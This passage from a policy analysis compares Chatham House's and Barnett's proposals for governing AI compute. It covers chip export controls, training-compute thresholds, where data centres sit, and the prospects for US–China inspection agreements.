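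Chatham House's evidence shows that chip controls leak, but is less informative about how effective they remain. Huawei's output would be far closer to Nvidia's if it could buy EUV machines and memory freely. The proposed layers also depend on the hardware supply being concentrated. A threshold for training works only if regulators know who has enough chips to cross it, and a developer with its own unregistered data centre never has to pass an identity check. Barnett's policy would keep Chatham House's layers effective for longer.

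Chatham House and Barnett disagree more sharply about who should hold the infrastructure. Chatham House wants like-minded states to spread it among themselves so that no single government controls every layer, while Barnett wants fewer places to inspect. Allied countries could do some of both by building more data centres while buying their chips from the same few factories.

A lasting limit on training would need an agreement between the United States and China, but Barnett's plan could make one harder to reach. He advises keeping chipmaking equipment from countries unlikely to cooperate, which in practice would continue the pressure on China. That preserves American leverage but also gives Chinese leaders a reason to see inspections as another attempt to hold their country back.

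If China builds a full supply chain, the United States will no longer be able to set conditions for Chinese developers on its own. The two governments could still inspect each other's factories and data centres, since a Chinese chip factory is as large and visible as a Taiwanese one. Both would have to agree to the inspections, because neither could impose them on the other by withholding chips.
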